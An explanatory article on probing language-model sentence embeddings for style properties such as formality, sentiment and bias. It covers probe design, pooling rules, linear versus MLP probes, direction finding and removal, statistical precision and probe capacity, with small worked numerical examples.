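# Probing language-model sentence embeddings for formality, sentiment and bias

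## What a style probe is and what it is meant to show

Probing is a method for finding out what information a language model's internal numbers carry. A language model turns every sentence into vectors, which are ordered lists of numbers. A researcher gathers sentences that people have already labelled (as formal or informal, for instance), records the model's vectors for them, and trains a small separate program, called a probe, to predict the label from the vector alone. If the probe labels new sentences correctly, something in the vectors correlates with formality. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) count probes among the most widely used tools for studying the internals of neural networks in their survey of such methods, *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

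A style probe predicts a property of a text's wording. Formality is the clearest example. Researchers also build probes for sentiment (whether a text expresses a positive or negative opinion) and for several things called bias. It is disputed whether sentiment and bias count as style.

### From a sentence to a vector

*Deep Learning for Text Style Transfer* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2022), a survey of systems that rewrite text in another style, gives the examples "Come and sit!" and "Please consider taking a seat." Both invite someone to sit down, but the first is informal and the second is formal.

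A model first splits each sentence into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The informal version has about four tokens and the formal one about six. Each token gets a vector, typically with hundreds or thousands of entries, and these vectors pass through a stack of layers. Every layer recalculates each token's vector using the vectors of other tokens, so after a few layers the numbers for "seat" also depend on the "Please" at the start. A pre-trained language model that turns text into vectors this way is called an encoder. "Pre-trained" means that its makers have already set its weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what each layer computes, by running it over a large body of text, usually to predict missing or upcoming words.

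A language model produces one vector per token, which makes a four-token sentence awkward to compare with a six-token one. A pooling rule, such as taking the average, combines a sentence's token vectors into a single vector called the sentence embedding. This embedding has the same number of entries however long the sentence is.

The probe is a classifier that assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the embedding's entries and compares it with a threshold. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) probe has one or more hidden layers between the embedding and the output, so it can learn curved boundaries. In both cases the encoder is frozen, so training changes only the probe's weights.

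Researchers usually measure a probe's success by its held-out accuracy, the share of correct labels on sentences kept out of its training. This figure means little without the chance level, the score possible without looking at the vectors, for example by always giving the most common label. An accuracy of 60% is weak with equal numbers of formal and informal sentences, where chance is 50%, but strong with twenty equally common labels, where chance is 5%.

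### What counts as style

Linguists and computer scientists have used "style" in so many ways that some scholars would rather drop the word. In *A Survey on Representing Linguistic Style*, Wegmann, Aggazzotti and colleagues (2026) propose a working definition of a style as distinctive patterns in the language of an object of study, such as one person or a group of authors writing in a given situation. These patterns may be in vocabulary, grammar, word forms, spelling, pronunciation or the organisation of a longer text. They "should not chiefly measure, but can correlate with, semantic meaning". In *Does It Capture STEL?* (2021), Anna Wegmann and Dong Nguyen gave annotators a simpler definition, in which content is what someone says and style is how they say it.

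Style can correlate with content, which matters for probing. Wegmann and colleagues give the example of a person who talks more casually about American football than about ballroom dance. A probe trained on that person's sentences could score well on formality by detecting football. Some linguists doubt that anyone can fully separate style from content. Style is also relative. "How are you?" is easily judged more formal than "What's up?", but it is much less clear whether "How are you?" is formal on its own. A probe with two labels still has to label it formal or informal.

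*STEB* (Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti, 2026), a benchmark for comparing embeddings on style, turns this definition into three tests. The tests check whether an embedding carries linguistic features, whether it captures the patterns of dialects, genres, individual authors and other objects of study, and whether it responds more to style than to content.

Formality fits the definition well, since the two invitations to sit differ in little else. Sentiment fits badly, because "The soup was wonderful" and "The soup was awful" make opposite claims. Researchers call sentiment a style because of what Jin and colleagues describe as a data-driven definition, in which whatever varies between two collections of text is style and whatever stays constant is content. When researchers sort Yelp restaurant reviews by star rating into a positive and a negative collection, sentiment becomes the "style"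 under this definition. Jin and colleagues use the word in this broad sense themselves, but list sentiment as a content preference. Dongyeop Kang and Eduard Hovy included sentiment among the fifteen styles of their benchmark in *Style is NOT a single variable* (2019), next to formality and politeness. Wegmann and colleagues object that linguists would not count sentiment as a style.

Bias is harder to classify as style or content because the word covers several things. Jin and colleagues class biased versus neutral wording as a style feature, along with formality, but class Democratic versus Republican text as a content preference. That seems right, because a slanted sentence and a neutral one can report the same event, whereas supporters of two parties often write about different events. The labels can also be unreliable. Researchers sometimes derive them automatically from information about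 the author or the source, and when human annotators try to judge political slant or gendered tone in such text, they disagree with one another or cannot decide at a rate Jin and colleagues call concerning. Researchers can still train a probe despite these problems, because training needs only vectors and labels.

### The probing framework

Belinkov (2021) critically reviews the method in *Probing Classifiers* and supplies the notation that many later studies follow. The original model *f* maps an input *x* to an output, which for a language model might be the next word. Along the way it computes fₗ(x), the representation of *x* at layer *l*. The probe *g* maps fₗ(x) to a predicted property, ẑ. The model learned its task on the original dataset, Dₒ, while the probing dataset, Dₚ, pairs each input with its true label *z*. In a formality study, *x* is a sentence such as "Come and sit!", fₗ(x)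 is its embedding at the chosen layer, and *z* is "informal".

Belinkov writes the resulting score as PERF(g, f, Dₒ, Dₚ). The score depends on more than the encoder, so a stronger probe or a different set of labelled sentences can change it even if the encoder stays the same. Belinkov asks whether a score of 87.8 is high or low, which can't be answered without something to compare it with. Lower reference points include always predicting the majority label and a probe trained on simpler vectors. For an upper reference point, researchers have used human performance or a dedicated model that learns the property directly from the text. Belinkov concludes that absolute claims about the quality of a representation are hard to support, while relative claims, such as that a property is easier to extract from one layer than from another, are easier to support.

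### Ten tasks from 2018

The first studies of this kind, in 2015, trained classifiers on vectors for single words. Work on whole sentences followed within a year or two, and *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\*, vector* (Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2018) built on it with a standard set of ten tasks. They drew sentences of 5 to 28 words from a corpus of books, with 100,000 for training and 10,000 for testing in each task, and balanced the labels. They also designed the tasks to guard against shortcuts such as memorizing words. In the tense task, for example, no verb form that decides the label appears in both the training and the test sentences.

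The table gives some of the accuracies, in percent, that Conneau and colleagues obtained with an MLP probe. "Averaged word vectors" means an embedding that is the mean of fixed vectors for the sentence's words. The last column is for an encoder trained to translate English into German.

| What the probe predicts | Majority label | Averaged word vectors | Translation encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length, in six bands | 20.0 | 66.6 | 79.9 |
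| Which of 1,000 words the sentence contains | 0.5 | 91.6 | 56.0 |
| Depth of the grammatical tree | 17.9 | 37.1 | 52.3 |
| Top-level sentence structure | 5.0 | 68.1 | 82.2 |
| Whether two neighbouring words are swapped | 50.0 | 50.8 | 72.1 |
| Tense of the main verb | 50.0 | 89.1 | 90.5 |
| Subject singular or plural | 50.0 | 82.1 | 90.9 |
| Object singular or plural | 50.0 | 79.8 | 89.5 |
| Whether an odd noun or verb replaces the original | 50.0 | 54.2 | 73.4 |
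| Whether two clauses are in reversed order | 50.0 | 54.8 | 76.2 |

Averaging discards word order, so a probe cannot detect swapped words from the averaged vectors. The 89.1% accuracy on tense is more surprising, because finding the main verb ought to require some grammar. Conneau and colleagues attribute this to redundancy, since the main verb has the same tense as most of the other verbs in 95.2% of the test sentences. The probe can therefore predict the right label even if the embedding does not represent which verb is the main one.

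None of the ten tasks concerns style, but researchers later used the procedure to study it. Rivera Soto and colleagues cite the procedure for the probing part of STEB, where they train a logistic regression, a common kind of linear probe, on frozen embeddings to predict linguistic features. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026), a study of how to choose the layer to probe, still adopts Belinkov's set-up as standard.

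### Three meanings of "encodes"

Conneau and colleagues interpreted a successful probe as showing that the encoder stores "readable" information. Other early papers referred to quality or extractability, and Belinkov notes that these terms were often not precisely defined. The sentence "the model encodes formality" is also imprecise and can mean at least three things.

The weakest claim is that formality is decodable, meaning that some probe can predict it from the vectors of sentences it was not trained on. Held-out accuracy clearly above a sensible baseline supports this claim. A failed probe does not prove that formality can't be decoded, since the probe may have been too simple for the task, as Barez and colleagues point out. A good score also does not measure how large a part formality plays in the vectors. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) trained two probes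 on a speech model and recovered the speaker's identity with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%. They decline to conclude that the speaker matters more to the representation, because the two scores have no common scale. A probe may also be detecting a correlated property. For example, a probe for grammatical category may be recognising individual words, most of which belong to one category, and a formality probe could similarly rely on "please".

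Saying that formality is easy to decode is a stronger claim than saying it can be decoded at all, because a powerful probe can learn much of the task itself. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes how a probe could recover a property from surface patterns or memorised examples when the model has no representation of it. Evidence that formality is easy to decode therefore has to take into account how simple the probe is, how well it does on a control task with random labels, or how many bits are needed to transmit the labels given the vectors.

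The strongest claim is that the model uses the information, meaning that its output would change if the trace of formality in its vectors changed. Even high accuracy from a simple probe cannot establish this, because the probe is trained after the encoder and the procedure does not test what the later layers do with the vector. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), Abhilasha Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models on data in which a linguistic property never varied, so it could not help with the task, yet probes still recovered the property. Evidence of use comes from interventions, in which a researcher alters the vectors and observes the output. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports both kinds of measurement. For Qwen3 14B, a linear method often recovered a concept's broader category fairly well, but the directions it found only weakly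 controlled the words the model predicted.

Philosophers have asked which of these claims justifies saying that a model "represents" a property. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, sets three criteria. A pattern of activity must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the property, so that it can explain the system's failures as well as its successes. *Representation in large language models* (2025) keeps the first criterion almost unchanged and includes criteria similar to the second, but rejects the third as unnecessary for deciding whether something is a representation. On both accounts, decoding a property from a model's activity is not enough to show that the model represents it.

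### Probing, fine-tuning and prompting

A researcher who only wants a good formality detector can instead fine-tune the encoder, which means continuing to train it on the labelled sentences. This changes the encoder's weights, so its vectors can come to separate formal from informal text even if they did not before. The accuracy then measures what the encoder can learn from the labels and is no longer evidence of what it learned in pre-training. Belinkov cites work by Alex Tamkin and colleagues, who found that the layers with the best probing scores were not always those that mattered most in fine-tuning.

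The other option is to prompt a model with a question such as "Is this sentence formal or informal?", which tests whether it can state the answer. The reply depends on the wording of the question and on the whole computation from first layer to last, so a correct reply does not show that any particular vector contains the information. A probe also works just as well on encoders that cannot answer questions. Embeddings also take little computation. Rivera Soto and colleagues compared an encoder built to recognise authors with GPT-5.2, a generative model that OpenAI has since superseded, on a small task of finding other texts by the same writer. The encoder ranked a correct text first in 83% of cases, compared with 59% for GPT-5.2, and needed less than a 750th of the computation.

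## How a style probe is trained on frozen sentence vectors

Fitting a style probe takes little computation because the encoder processes each sentence only once. A researcher stores the vectors and can then fit hundreds of probes to them on an ordinary computer. The most important choices are which layer to read and how to pool the token vectors before fitting, and how to pick among the fitted probes afterward.

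### Labelled sentences and stored vectors

The researcher first needs labeled sentences. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (Yao, Anand and colleagues, 2026) uses 4,997 questions from Twitter that annotators had marked as rhetorical or as requests for information. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (Said, Oguntade and colleagues, 2026) studies sentiment with 100 pairs of messages per language. Each pair has one pleased message and one annoyed message on the same topic.

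Researchers can also create the labels themselves. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, took 50,000 sentences from existing text collections and damaged a copy of each by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. They labelled the originals grammatical and the copies ungrammatical. In a check of 5,000 pairs, a language model classified 93.72% of the damaged sentences as ungrammatical, so a few percent of these labels are probably wrong. Grammaticality is not a style attribute, but the procedure is the same.

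The researcher then runs every sentence through the frozen encoder and saves the token vectors at each layer. Said and colleagues count the input vectors, before any layer has mixed information between tokens, as layer 0, so a 12-layer encoder provides 13 sets of token vectors. Software usually processes sentences in batches and fills up the shorter ones with padding tokens, which contain no text. Pooling has to skip these tokens, or the average for a short sentence would consist mostly of padding.

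Intermediate layers often work better than the final one. *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) cites a comparison across 32 embedding tasks that found this, and Wang and colleagues also got their best results from middle layers. But the best layer varies by model. *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) compared three layers in each of three models and found the best one at the end of Llama-3.1-8B but halfway through Mistral-7B. Researchers therefore usually try several layers and choose one by its score.

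### Pooling the token vectors

Suppose a sentence has *T* tokens with vectors h₁, h₂, …, h_T at the chosen layer. Four pooling rules are common:

- First-token pooling keeps h₁ and discards the rest. In BERT, an encoder from 2018, the first token is a special one called CLS (for "classification"), so researchers also call this rule CLS pooling.
- Mean pooling averages all the vectors: (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_T)/T.
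- Max pooling takes, for each entry, the largest value that any token has there.
- Last-token pooling keeps only h_T.

The choice of pooling rule depends on the direction in which the encoder reads. BERT and its relatives read both ways, so every token's vector can draw on the whole sentence. Mean pooling works well for them, and CLS pooling is at least possible. GPT, Llama and most other models that generate text read from left to right, so a token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it. Only the last vector can therefore draw on the whole sentence, and the first contains nothing about the tokens that follow. In STEB, Rivera Soto and colleagues accordingly use mean pooling for encoders that read both ways and last-token pooling for left-to-right models.

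In *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge*, Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues (2020) compared CLS pooling, once the default for BERT, with mean pooling. They trained 390 linear probes on BERT and two similar encoders, RoBERTa and ALBERT, using three of the ten tasks from 2018: swapped words, odd words and reversed clauses. Mean pooling generally did better on all three. The gap was especially clear for RoBERTa on reversed clauses, where it did much worse than the other two encoders with CLS pooling but better than both with mean pooling. Mosbach and colleagues attribute this to RoBERTa's pre-training, which included no task about whole sentences and so did not train the first token to summarise one.

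Pooling also affected the conclusions about fine-tuning. Fine-tuning the encoders to judge grammaticality raised accuracy on swapped words in the upper layers by 3.39 to 5.35 points with CLS pooling, but by only 0.66 to 1.74 points with mean pooling. Even after these gains, CLS pooling was not significantly more accurate than mean pooling on the original encoders. At least part of the apparent new grammatical knowledge was therefore information that the other tokens' vectors already contained before fine-tuning.

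For left-to-right models, both mean and last-token pooling have known weaknesses. *MEXA* (2024) points out that a plain average favours the beginning of a sentence, because the first word can influence every token's vector and the last word only its own. One remedy is to weight later tokens more heavily. The last token's vector is used to predict the next token, so it summarises the sentence only as a by-product, if at all. The PromptEOL method addresses this by asking the model to express the sentence in one word and reading the vector at the end of that prompt.

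Agarwal compared 19 pooling strategies on 17 concepts, including academic tone, bureaucratic language and deference. The scores below are averages over the concepts and three left-to-right models. AUROC is the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen positive text a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so random guessing gives 0.5.

| Pooling rule | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Best of the 19 (a hierarchical scheme) | 0.780 |
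| Mean | 0.770 |
| Last token | 0.764 |
| Max | 0.748 |
| First token | 0.502 |

First-token pooling performs at chance, as expected. The differences among the other rules look small, partly because six of the concepts were easy under almost any rule. On moderately difficult concepts, the best scheme beat last-token pooling by 0.042 to 0.113. Agarwal's texts were mostly passages of 300 to 500 tokens, so results may differ for single sentences. Yao and colleagues used much shorter texts, averaging 39 and 59 tokens, and found last-token pooling at least as accurate as mean pooling and more stable across layers. Their Twitter data puts the question at the end of the text, which may have helped last-token pooling.

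Max pooling can pick up a signal that appears in only a few tokens, but a single extreme value can distort the result. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), max pooling did best on two of the three classification tasks, and last-token pooling did best on the third, which was the easiest. More complex pooling methods don't reliably help. In *EmbeddingGemma* (2025), plain averaging beat attention pooling, which learns how much weight to give each token.

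The gaps between pooling rules are much larger when researchers compare embeddings directly, without training a probe. *Hierarchical Token Prepending* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used Mistral-7B to search for documents by similarity. On one collection of scientific claims, mean pooling scored 42.1 out of 100 and last-token pooling scored 0.35. A probe can learn to ignore whatever dominates the last token's vector, but a similarity search can't, so such results are little help in choosing a pooling rule for probing.

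Pooling also complicates comparisons between encoders. STEB's probing tasks have five equally common labels, so chance is 20%. On these tasks, RoBERTa-large reached 57.9% with mean pooling, and the left-to-right model Qwen3.5-4B-Base reached 43.0% with last-token pooling. Some of that gap may come from the difference in pooling rather than from the models.

### Splitting and standardising

The researcher divides the labelled sentences into three sets, using the training set to fit the probe's weights, the validation set to choose settings such as the layer, and the test set to measure the final accuracy. Yao and colleagues used 3,200 questions for training, 797 for validation and 1,000 for testing. Sentences that share a topic or belong to a matched pair should go into the same set.

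The entries of an embedding can differ widely in scale, so researchers often standardise them. They subtract from each entry hⱼ its mean mⱼ and divide by its standard deviation cⱼ:

zⱼ = (hⱼ − mⱼ) / cⱼ

The means and standard deviations used to standardise the vectors should come from the training set alone, so that the test sentences don't influence the probe's input. Standardising matters because most probes penalise large weights, and an entry with a small range needs a large weight to have much effect. Without standardising, the penalty would fall mainly on those entries.

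### The logistic-regression probe

Logistic regression, the usual linear probe, has a vector of weights *w* and a constant *b*. For a standardised embedding *z* it computes a score,

s = w·z + b,

where w·z is the weighted sum of the entries. The sigmoid function turns the score into a probability between 0 and 1:

p = σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

If the label 1 stands for "formal", *p* is the probe's estimated probability that the sentence is formal. The probe classifies the sentence as formal when *p* exceeds 0.5, which happens exactly when *s* is positive.

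Training looks for the *w* and *b* that minimise a loss over the *N* training sentences, where yᵢ is the label (1 or 0) of sentence *i* and pᵢ the probe's estimate:

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] + λ‖w‖²

For each sentence, the part in square brackets is the logarithm of the probability that the probe gave to the correct label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.30, so the loss is largest when the probe is confidently wrong. The last term is the L2 penalty, a constant λ times the sum of the squared weights. Without it, a probe that already labels every training sentence correctly could keep lowering its loss indefinitely by making its weights larger. Probes often reach this point, because an embedding with hundreds of entries gives even a linear probe a lot of freedom to fit its training data.

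A larger penalty strength λ keeps the weights smaller. Rivera Soto and colleagues try four strengths between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻² and use the one that performs best on validation data. Said and colleagues use one fixed strength for all their models, which is simpler but may suit some models better than others.

### Four sentences by hand

An invented encoder with only two entries per embedding is enough to show the whole calculation. It produces these vectors, which need no standardising for this purpose:

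| Sentence | Style | Content | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We regret the delay." | formal | apology | (3, 1) |
| "Could you assist me?" | formal | request | (1, −1) |
| "Sorry it's late!" | informal | apology | (−1, 1) |
| "Gimme a hand!" | informal | request | (−3, −1) |

The second entry depends only on content and is 1 for an apology and −1 for a request. The first entry is the sum of 2 or −2 for formality and 1 or −1 for content.

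Training starts from w = (0, 0) and b = 0, so every score is 0, every probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Each sentence contributes an update to the weights equal to its error, y − p, times its embedding. The two formal sentences have an error of 0.5, so the first contributes 0.5 × (3, 1) = (1.5, 0.5) and the second (0.5, −0.5). The two informal sentences have an error of −0.5, so the third contributes (0.5, −0.5) and the fourth (1.5, 0.5). The average update is (1, 0). With a step size of 1, the new weights are w = (1, 0), and b stays at 0 because the errors cancel out.

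The probe now labels all four sentences correctly, with scores of 3, 1, −1 and −3, and the loss has dropped to 0.18. The errors on the two middle sentences are 0.27 in size, against 0.05 for the other two, so the middle sentences dominate the next step. With λ = 0.01, that step moves the weights to about (1.19, −0.11), and the loss reaches its minimum at about (1.92, −1.03). The scores there are 4.72, 2.94, −2.94 and −4.72, and the probe gives every correct label a probability of at least 95%.

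The second entry gets a sizeable negative weight, even though it contains no information about formality, because subtracting it removes the content that obscures formality in the first entry.

### MLP probes

An MLP probe with one hidden layer inserts an extra step between the embedding and the score:

a = max(0, W₁z + b₁)
s = w₂·a + b₂

W₁ is a table of weights with one row per hidden unit. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and replaces a negative result with 0. The score is a weighted sum of the hidden units' outputs. The sigmoid and the loss stay the same, except that the penalty now covers both sets of weights.

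The hidden layer can capture patterns that no linear probe can. Suppose formal sentences were at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and informal ones at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). No straight line separates the two groups, but two hidden units, a₁ = max(0, z₁ + z₂) and a₂ = max(0, −z₁ − z₂), are enough to do so. Their sum is 2 for both formal sentences and 0 for both informal ones, so the score s = a₁ + a₂ − 1 labels all four correctly.

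The more flexible MLP probe has many more numbers to fit. For an embedding with 768 entries, a linear probe has 769 adjustable numbers and an MLP probe with 100 hidden units has 77,001. An MLP probe can also end up with different weights depending on where training starts, whereas logistic regression with an L2 penalty has a single best solution. Agarwal trained both kinds of probe on the same vectors. The MLP probe was clearly better for toxicity and deference, among other concepts, but did worse than the linear probe on expressions of cause and contrast, where both were near chance and the MLP probe overfitted its training data.

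### Two ways to define a direction

Besides labels, researchers often want a probe to give them a direction in the vector space along which formality varies, so that they can compare it with other directions, remove it from the embeddings or add it to them. The weight vector *w* of a linear probe is such a direction. If the researcher standardised the embeddings, they have to divide each weight *w*ⱼ by cⱼ, the standard deviation of dimension *j*, to express the direction in the original space.

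The other common definition needs no training. It subtracts the average embedding of the informal sentences, μ₀, from the average embedding of the formal ones, μ₁:

d = μ₁ − μ₀

In the example, the averages are (2, 0) and (−2, 0), so *d* = (4, 0). The probe's weight vector *w* is (1.92, −1.03). Both directions separate the four sentences perfectly, but they are 28 degrees apart, with a cosine similarity of 0.88 (1 means two vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are perpendicular). The angle depends on the penalty. A very strong penalty turns *w* towards *d*, the direction of the first training step, and a very weak one turns it towards (1, −1), which is 45 degrees from *d*.

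The difference of means is the average change in the embeddings from informal to formal. The weight vector describes how best to tell the two apart, which includes cancelling anything that interferes, such as content in the example. The same problem arises in decoding brain recordings. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* explains that a classifier can give weight to a source with no relevant signal simply to cancel correlated noise, and converts the weights into activation patterns before interpreting them. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), a study of how language models represent true and false statements, explains that when the directions of two features are not perpendicular, logistic regression can miss the direction of the feature it was meant to find, while the difference of means recovers it.

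Directions found by different methods differ more in real models. Yao and colleagues found cosines mostly below 0.7 between the difference of means and logistic-regression weights on their Twitter data, and around 0.5 on a second set from Reddit. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) compares three linear methods for predicting which of two conflicting instructions a model follows. At their best layers, all three reached a balanced accuracy of at least 0.81, but the average cosine between any two methods' directions was 0.02 to 0.30. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions, the size used by Llama-3.1-8B, would have an average cosine of about 0.01.

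It is less clear which definition classifies better. Yao and colleagues' trained probes beat the difference of means on Twitter questions, with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.9 against about 0.8, but only slightly on Reddit. In Agarwal's comparison, the difference of means scored slightly higher than logistic regression, at 0.737 against 0.731.

The difference of means seems more repeatable than the probe weights. Said and colleagues split their topics into two halves, used each method to compute a sentiment direction from each half, and measured the cosine between the two directions. The cosine was higher for the difference of means in all 23 combinations of model, language and pooling rule that they could compare. But it was sometimes very low even for that method. It was 0.10 for Yoruba sentences in one version of Google's Gemma 4, although a probe at the same layer labelled 62.5% of the test messages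 correctly. A researcher who wants to interpret a direction therefore needs to check that a second sample would give roughly the same one.

### Removing a direction

To remove a direction *v* from an embedding, a researcher first scales it to length 1, u = v/‖v‖, and then subtracts the part of the embedding that lies along it:

h′ = h − (u·h)u

The result has a score of exactly 0 along *u* for every sentence. Mathematicians call this operation a projection. Applied to the four sentences, it gives quite different results for the two directions:

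| Sentence | Without the difference of means | Without the probe's weight vector |
|---|---|---|
| "We regret the delay." (formal) | (0, 1) | (1.09, 2.03) |
| "Could you assist me?" (formal) | (0, −1) | (−0.19, −0.36) |
| "Sorry it's late!" (informal) | (0, 1) | (0.19, 0.36) |
| "Gimme a hand!" (informal) | (0, −1) | (−1.09, −2.03) |

Removing the difference of means makes the two apologies identical and the two requests identical, so no probe can recover their formality, though their content is intact. The weight vector was a good tool for reading formality, but removing it leaves some formality behind. A new linear probe can still label three of the four sentences correctly, for instance by calling a sentence formal when the second entry of its vector exceeds 1.

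*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) shows that the same thing happens in practice. After researchers remove a linear classifier's weight vector, another may still separate the classes fairly well. *Null It Out* (2020) therefore repeats the process, training a classifier, removing its direction, and training a new one on what is left until no classifier succeeds. Each round removes a dimension and anything else stored there. In the two-dimensional example, the second round would reduce all four embeddings to (0, 0), erasing the content as well.

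Removing the difference of means worked perfectly here because formality shifts both sentences by the same amount. With real sentences, the two classes can have the same mean but be distributed differently around it, which an MLP probe might detect.

### How precise an accuracy is

A test set is a sample, and another sample would give a somewhat different accuracy. If the probe's true accuracy is *p* and the test set has *n* independent sentences, the standard error of the measured accuracy is √(p(1 − p)/n). For an accuracy of 80% on 1,000 sentences, this is √(0.8 × 0.2/1000), or about 1.3 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about twice that far in each direction, so the result is 80% ± 2.5 points. The margin is 7.8 points with 100 sentences and 0.8 with 10,000.

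The formula assumes that the sentences are independent, which is doubtful when several share a topic or an author. Said and colleagues had four pairs of messages on each topic, so they estimated the uncertainty by resampling whole topics.

Comparing two probes on the same test set requires a different calculation, which uses only the sentences that exactly one probe gets right. Suppose one probe gets 81% of 1,000 sentences right and another gets 80%, and that on 100 of the sentences only one of the two is right. The first probe is then right on 55 of those 100 and the second on 45. A split like that could easily arise by chance, so the one-point lead is weak evidence that the first probe is better.

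### Choosing settings without the test set

A 12-layer encoder with 13 places to read vectors and three pooling rules gives 39 candidate probes. Reporting only the best score tends to overstate accuracy, because that score is partly luck. If all 39 had a true accuracy of 80% and their errors were independent, the highest score would average about 82.7% on 1,000 test sentences and about 88% on 100. If all 39 were only guessing between two labels, the best score on 100 sentences would still average about 61%. Scores from neighbouring layers tend to rise and fall together, which makes the overstatement smaller but does not remove it.

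The solution is to choose the layer, pooling rule and penalty on validation data and to use the test set once, for the chosen probe. Wang and colleagues chose their layer and penalty on artificially damaged sentences, then tested the probe on separate collections of sentences labelled for acceptability. A probe that had learned only to spot artificial damage would have failed this test. Agarwal chose each model's layer on training data using plain mean pooling, so that the choice would not favour whichever strategy later performed best. When labelled data are scarce, researchers can use cross-validation, in which each part of the training data serves in turn as the validation set.

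Using separate validation data makes a lucky result less likely, but a layer can still be chosen for the wrong reason. Said and colleagues chose the layer where the two halves of their data agreed most on a sentiment direction. For mean-pooled Yoruba sentences in the AfroLlama model, this was layer 2, with an agreement of 0.94. But the supposed sentiment direction at that layer had a cosine of 0.997 with a direction they computed for sentence length.

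## Probe capacity and control tasks

A formality probe's accuracy may come more from the probe's own training than from the encoder. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from vectors that preserve the whole input. How much a probe can learn by itself depends on its capacity, which is the number of different labellings it can learn. For a linear probe, a formula gives this number.

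### How many labellings a linear probe can fit

There are 2ᵖ ways to give each of *p* sentences one of two labels. *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* (Cover, 1964) counts how many of these a linear classifier can reproduce without error, drawing on several earlier proofs. The count depends on *N*, the number of values the classifier can adjust. A linear probe on embeddings with *d* entries adjusts *d* weights and a constant, so *N* = *d* + 1. The count also assumes that the embeddings are in general position, which for two-entry embeddings means that no three lie on one line.

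Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the formula by adding points one at a time. Let C(p, N) be the number of labellings of *p* sentences that the probe can fit. When another sentence joins them, each of these labellings still works with at least one label for the newcomer. It works with both labels if the probe's boundary can pass exactly through the new sentence, because a tiny shift then puts the sentence on either side. Forcing the boundary through a given point uses up one adjustable value, so this is possible for C(p, N − 1) of the labellings. Therefore:

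C(p + 1, N) = C(p, N) + C(p, N − 1)

A single sentence can have either label, so C(1, N) = 2. Applying the rule repeatedly from there gives

C(p, N) = 2 × [B(p − 1, 0) + B(p − 1, 1) + … + B(p − 1, N − 1)],

where B(n, i) is the number of ways to choose *i* items out of *n*. If *p* is no larger than *N*, the sum in brackets comes to 2ᵖ⁻¹, and the probe can fit all 2ᵖ labellings. A linear probe on *d*-dimensional vectors can thus fit every labelling of up to d + 1 sentences in general position.

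With two-entry embeddings, a linear probe can therefore fit all 8 labellings of three sentences, but only 14 of the 16 labellings of four. If the four sentences lie at the corners of a square, the two exceptions are the labellings that always give adjacent corners different labels. The earlier example needed hidden units to fit this pattern.

For embeddings with 768 entries, the formula gives these shares:

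| Training sentences | Share of all labellings that a linear probe can fit |
|---|---|
| Up to 769 | 100% |
| 1,500 | 84% |
| 1,538 | 50% |
| 1,600 | 6% |
| 2,000 | practically 0% |

A linear classifier can fit exactly half of all possible labelings when there are two sentences per adjustable value, so Cover proposed this ratio as its natural capacity. A perfect fit to 700 training sentences is no evidence about the encoder, since the probe could have fitted any labels, but a perfect fit to 2,000 would be very unlikely if the labels were random.

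Sentiment probes on Llama models, such as those in *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too* (2025), can take much longer vectors as input. If each sentence's vector has 12,288 entries (three 4,096-entry vectors joined end to end) and the training set has 6,920 sentences, the probe can fit any labelling of the training set perfectly, even a random one.

In practice the limits are less sharp. An L2 penalty can keep a probe from reaching fits that the count allows. Real embeddings may not be in general position, since near-duplicate sentences have almost identical vectors. The count also covers only perfect fits, and a probe can get most labels right on more sentences than it can fit perfectly.

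Probes with curved boundaries have much more capacity than linear ones. Adding the products of all pairs of entries as inputs gives a linear probe a curved boundary in the embedding space, and Cover's count still applies. With 768 entries, such a probe has 296,065 adjustable values and can fit any labelling of that many sentences, again assuming general position. Cover's count does not apply to MLP probes, but they can usually fit far more labellings than a linear probe.

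### What held-out accuracy rules out

Testing a probe on new sentences shows whether it has only memorised its training sentences. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), which covers 1,272 MLP probes on six language models, reports how common such memorisation can be with small datasets. It scores each probe by how often the right answer is among its ten highest-ranked answers. On the training data, 591 probes scored at least 95%. Of these, only 165 scored 50% or more on the test data, and the other 426 scored below 10%. The study says control tasks were designed to detect this gap, but an ordinary test set is enough to detect it.

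High-capacity probes generalise because sentences with the same label often have similar vectors. The training data alone do not settle how a new sentence should be classified. With 12,288 vector entries and 6,920 training sentences, some boundaries that fit all the training data classify a new sentence as formal and others classify it as informal. For random labels, this ambiguity persists even when data are plentiful. By Cover's formula, about half of all new examples are still ambiguous when there are three times as many training examples as entries. But Cover deliberately left out the tendency of examples in the same category to cluster together, which real probes rely on. High held-out accuracy therefore shows that the vectors contain some regularity connected with the labels.

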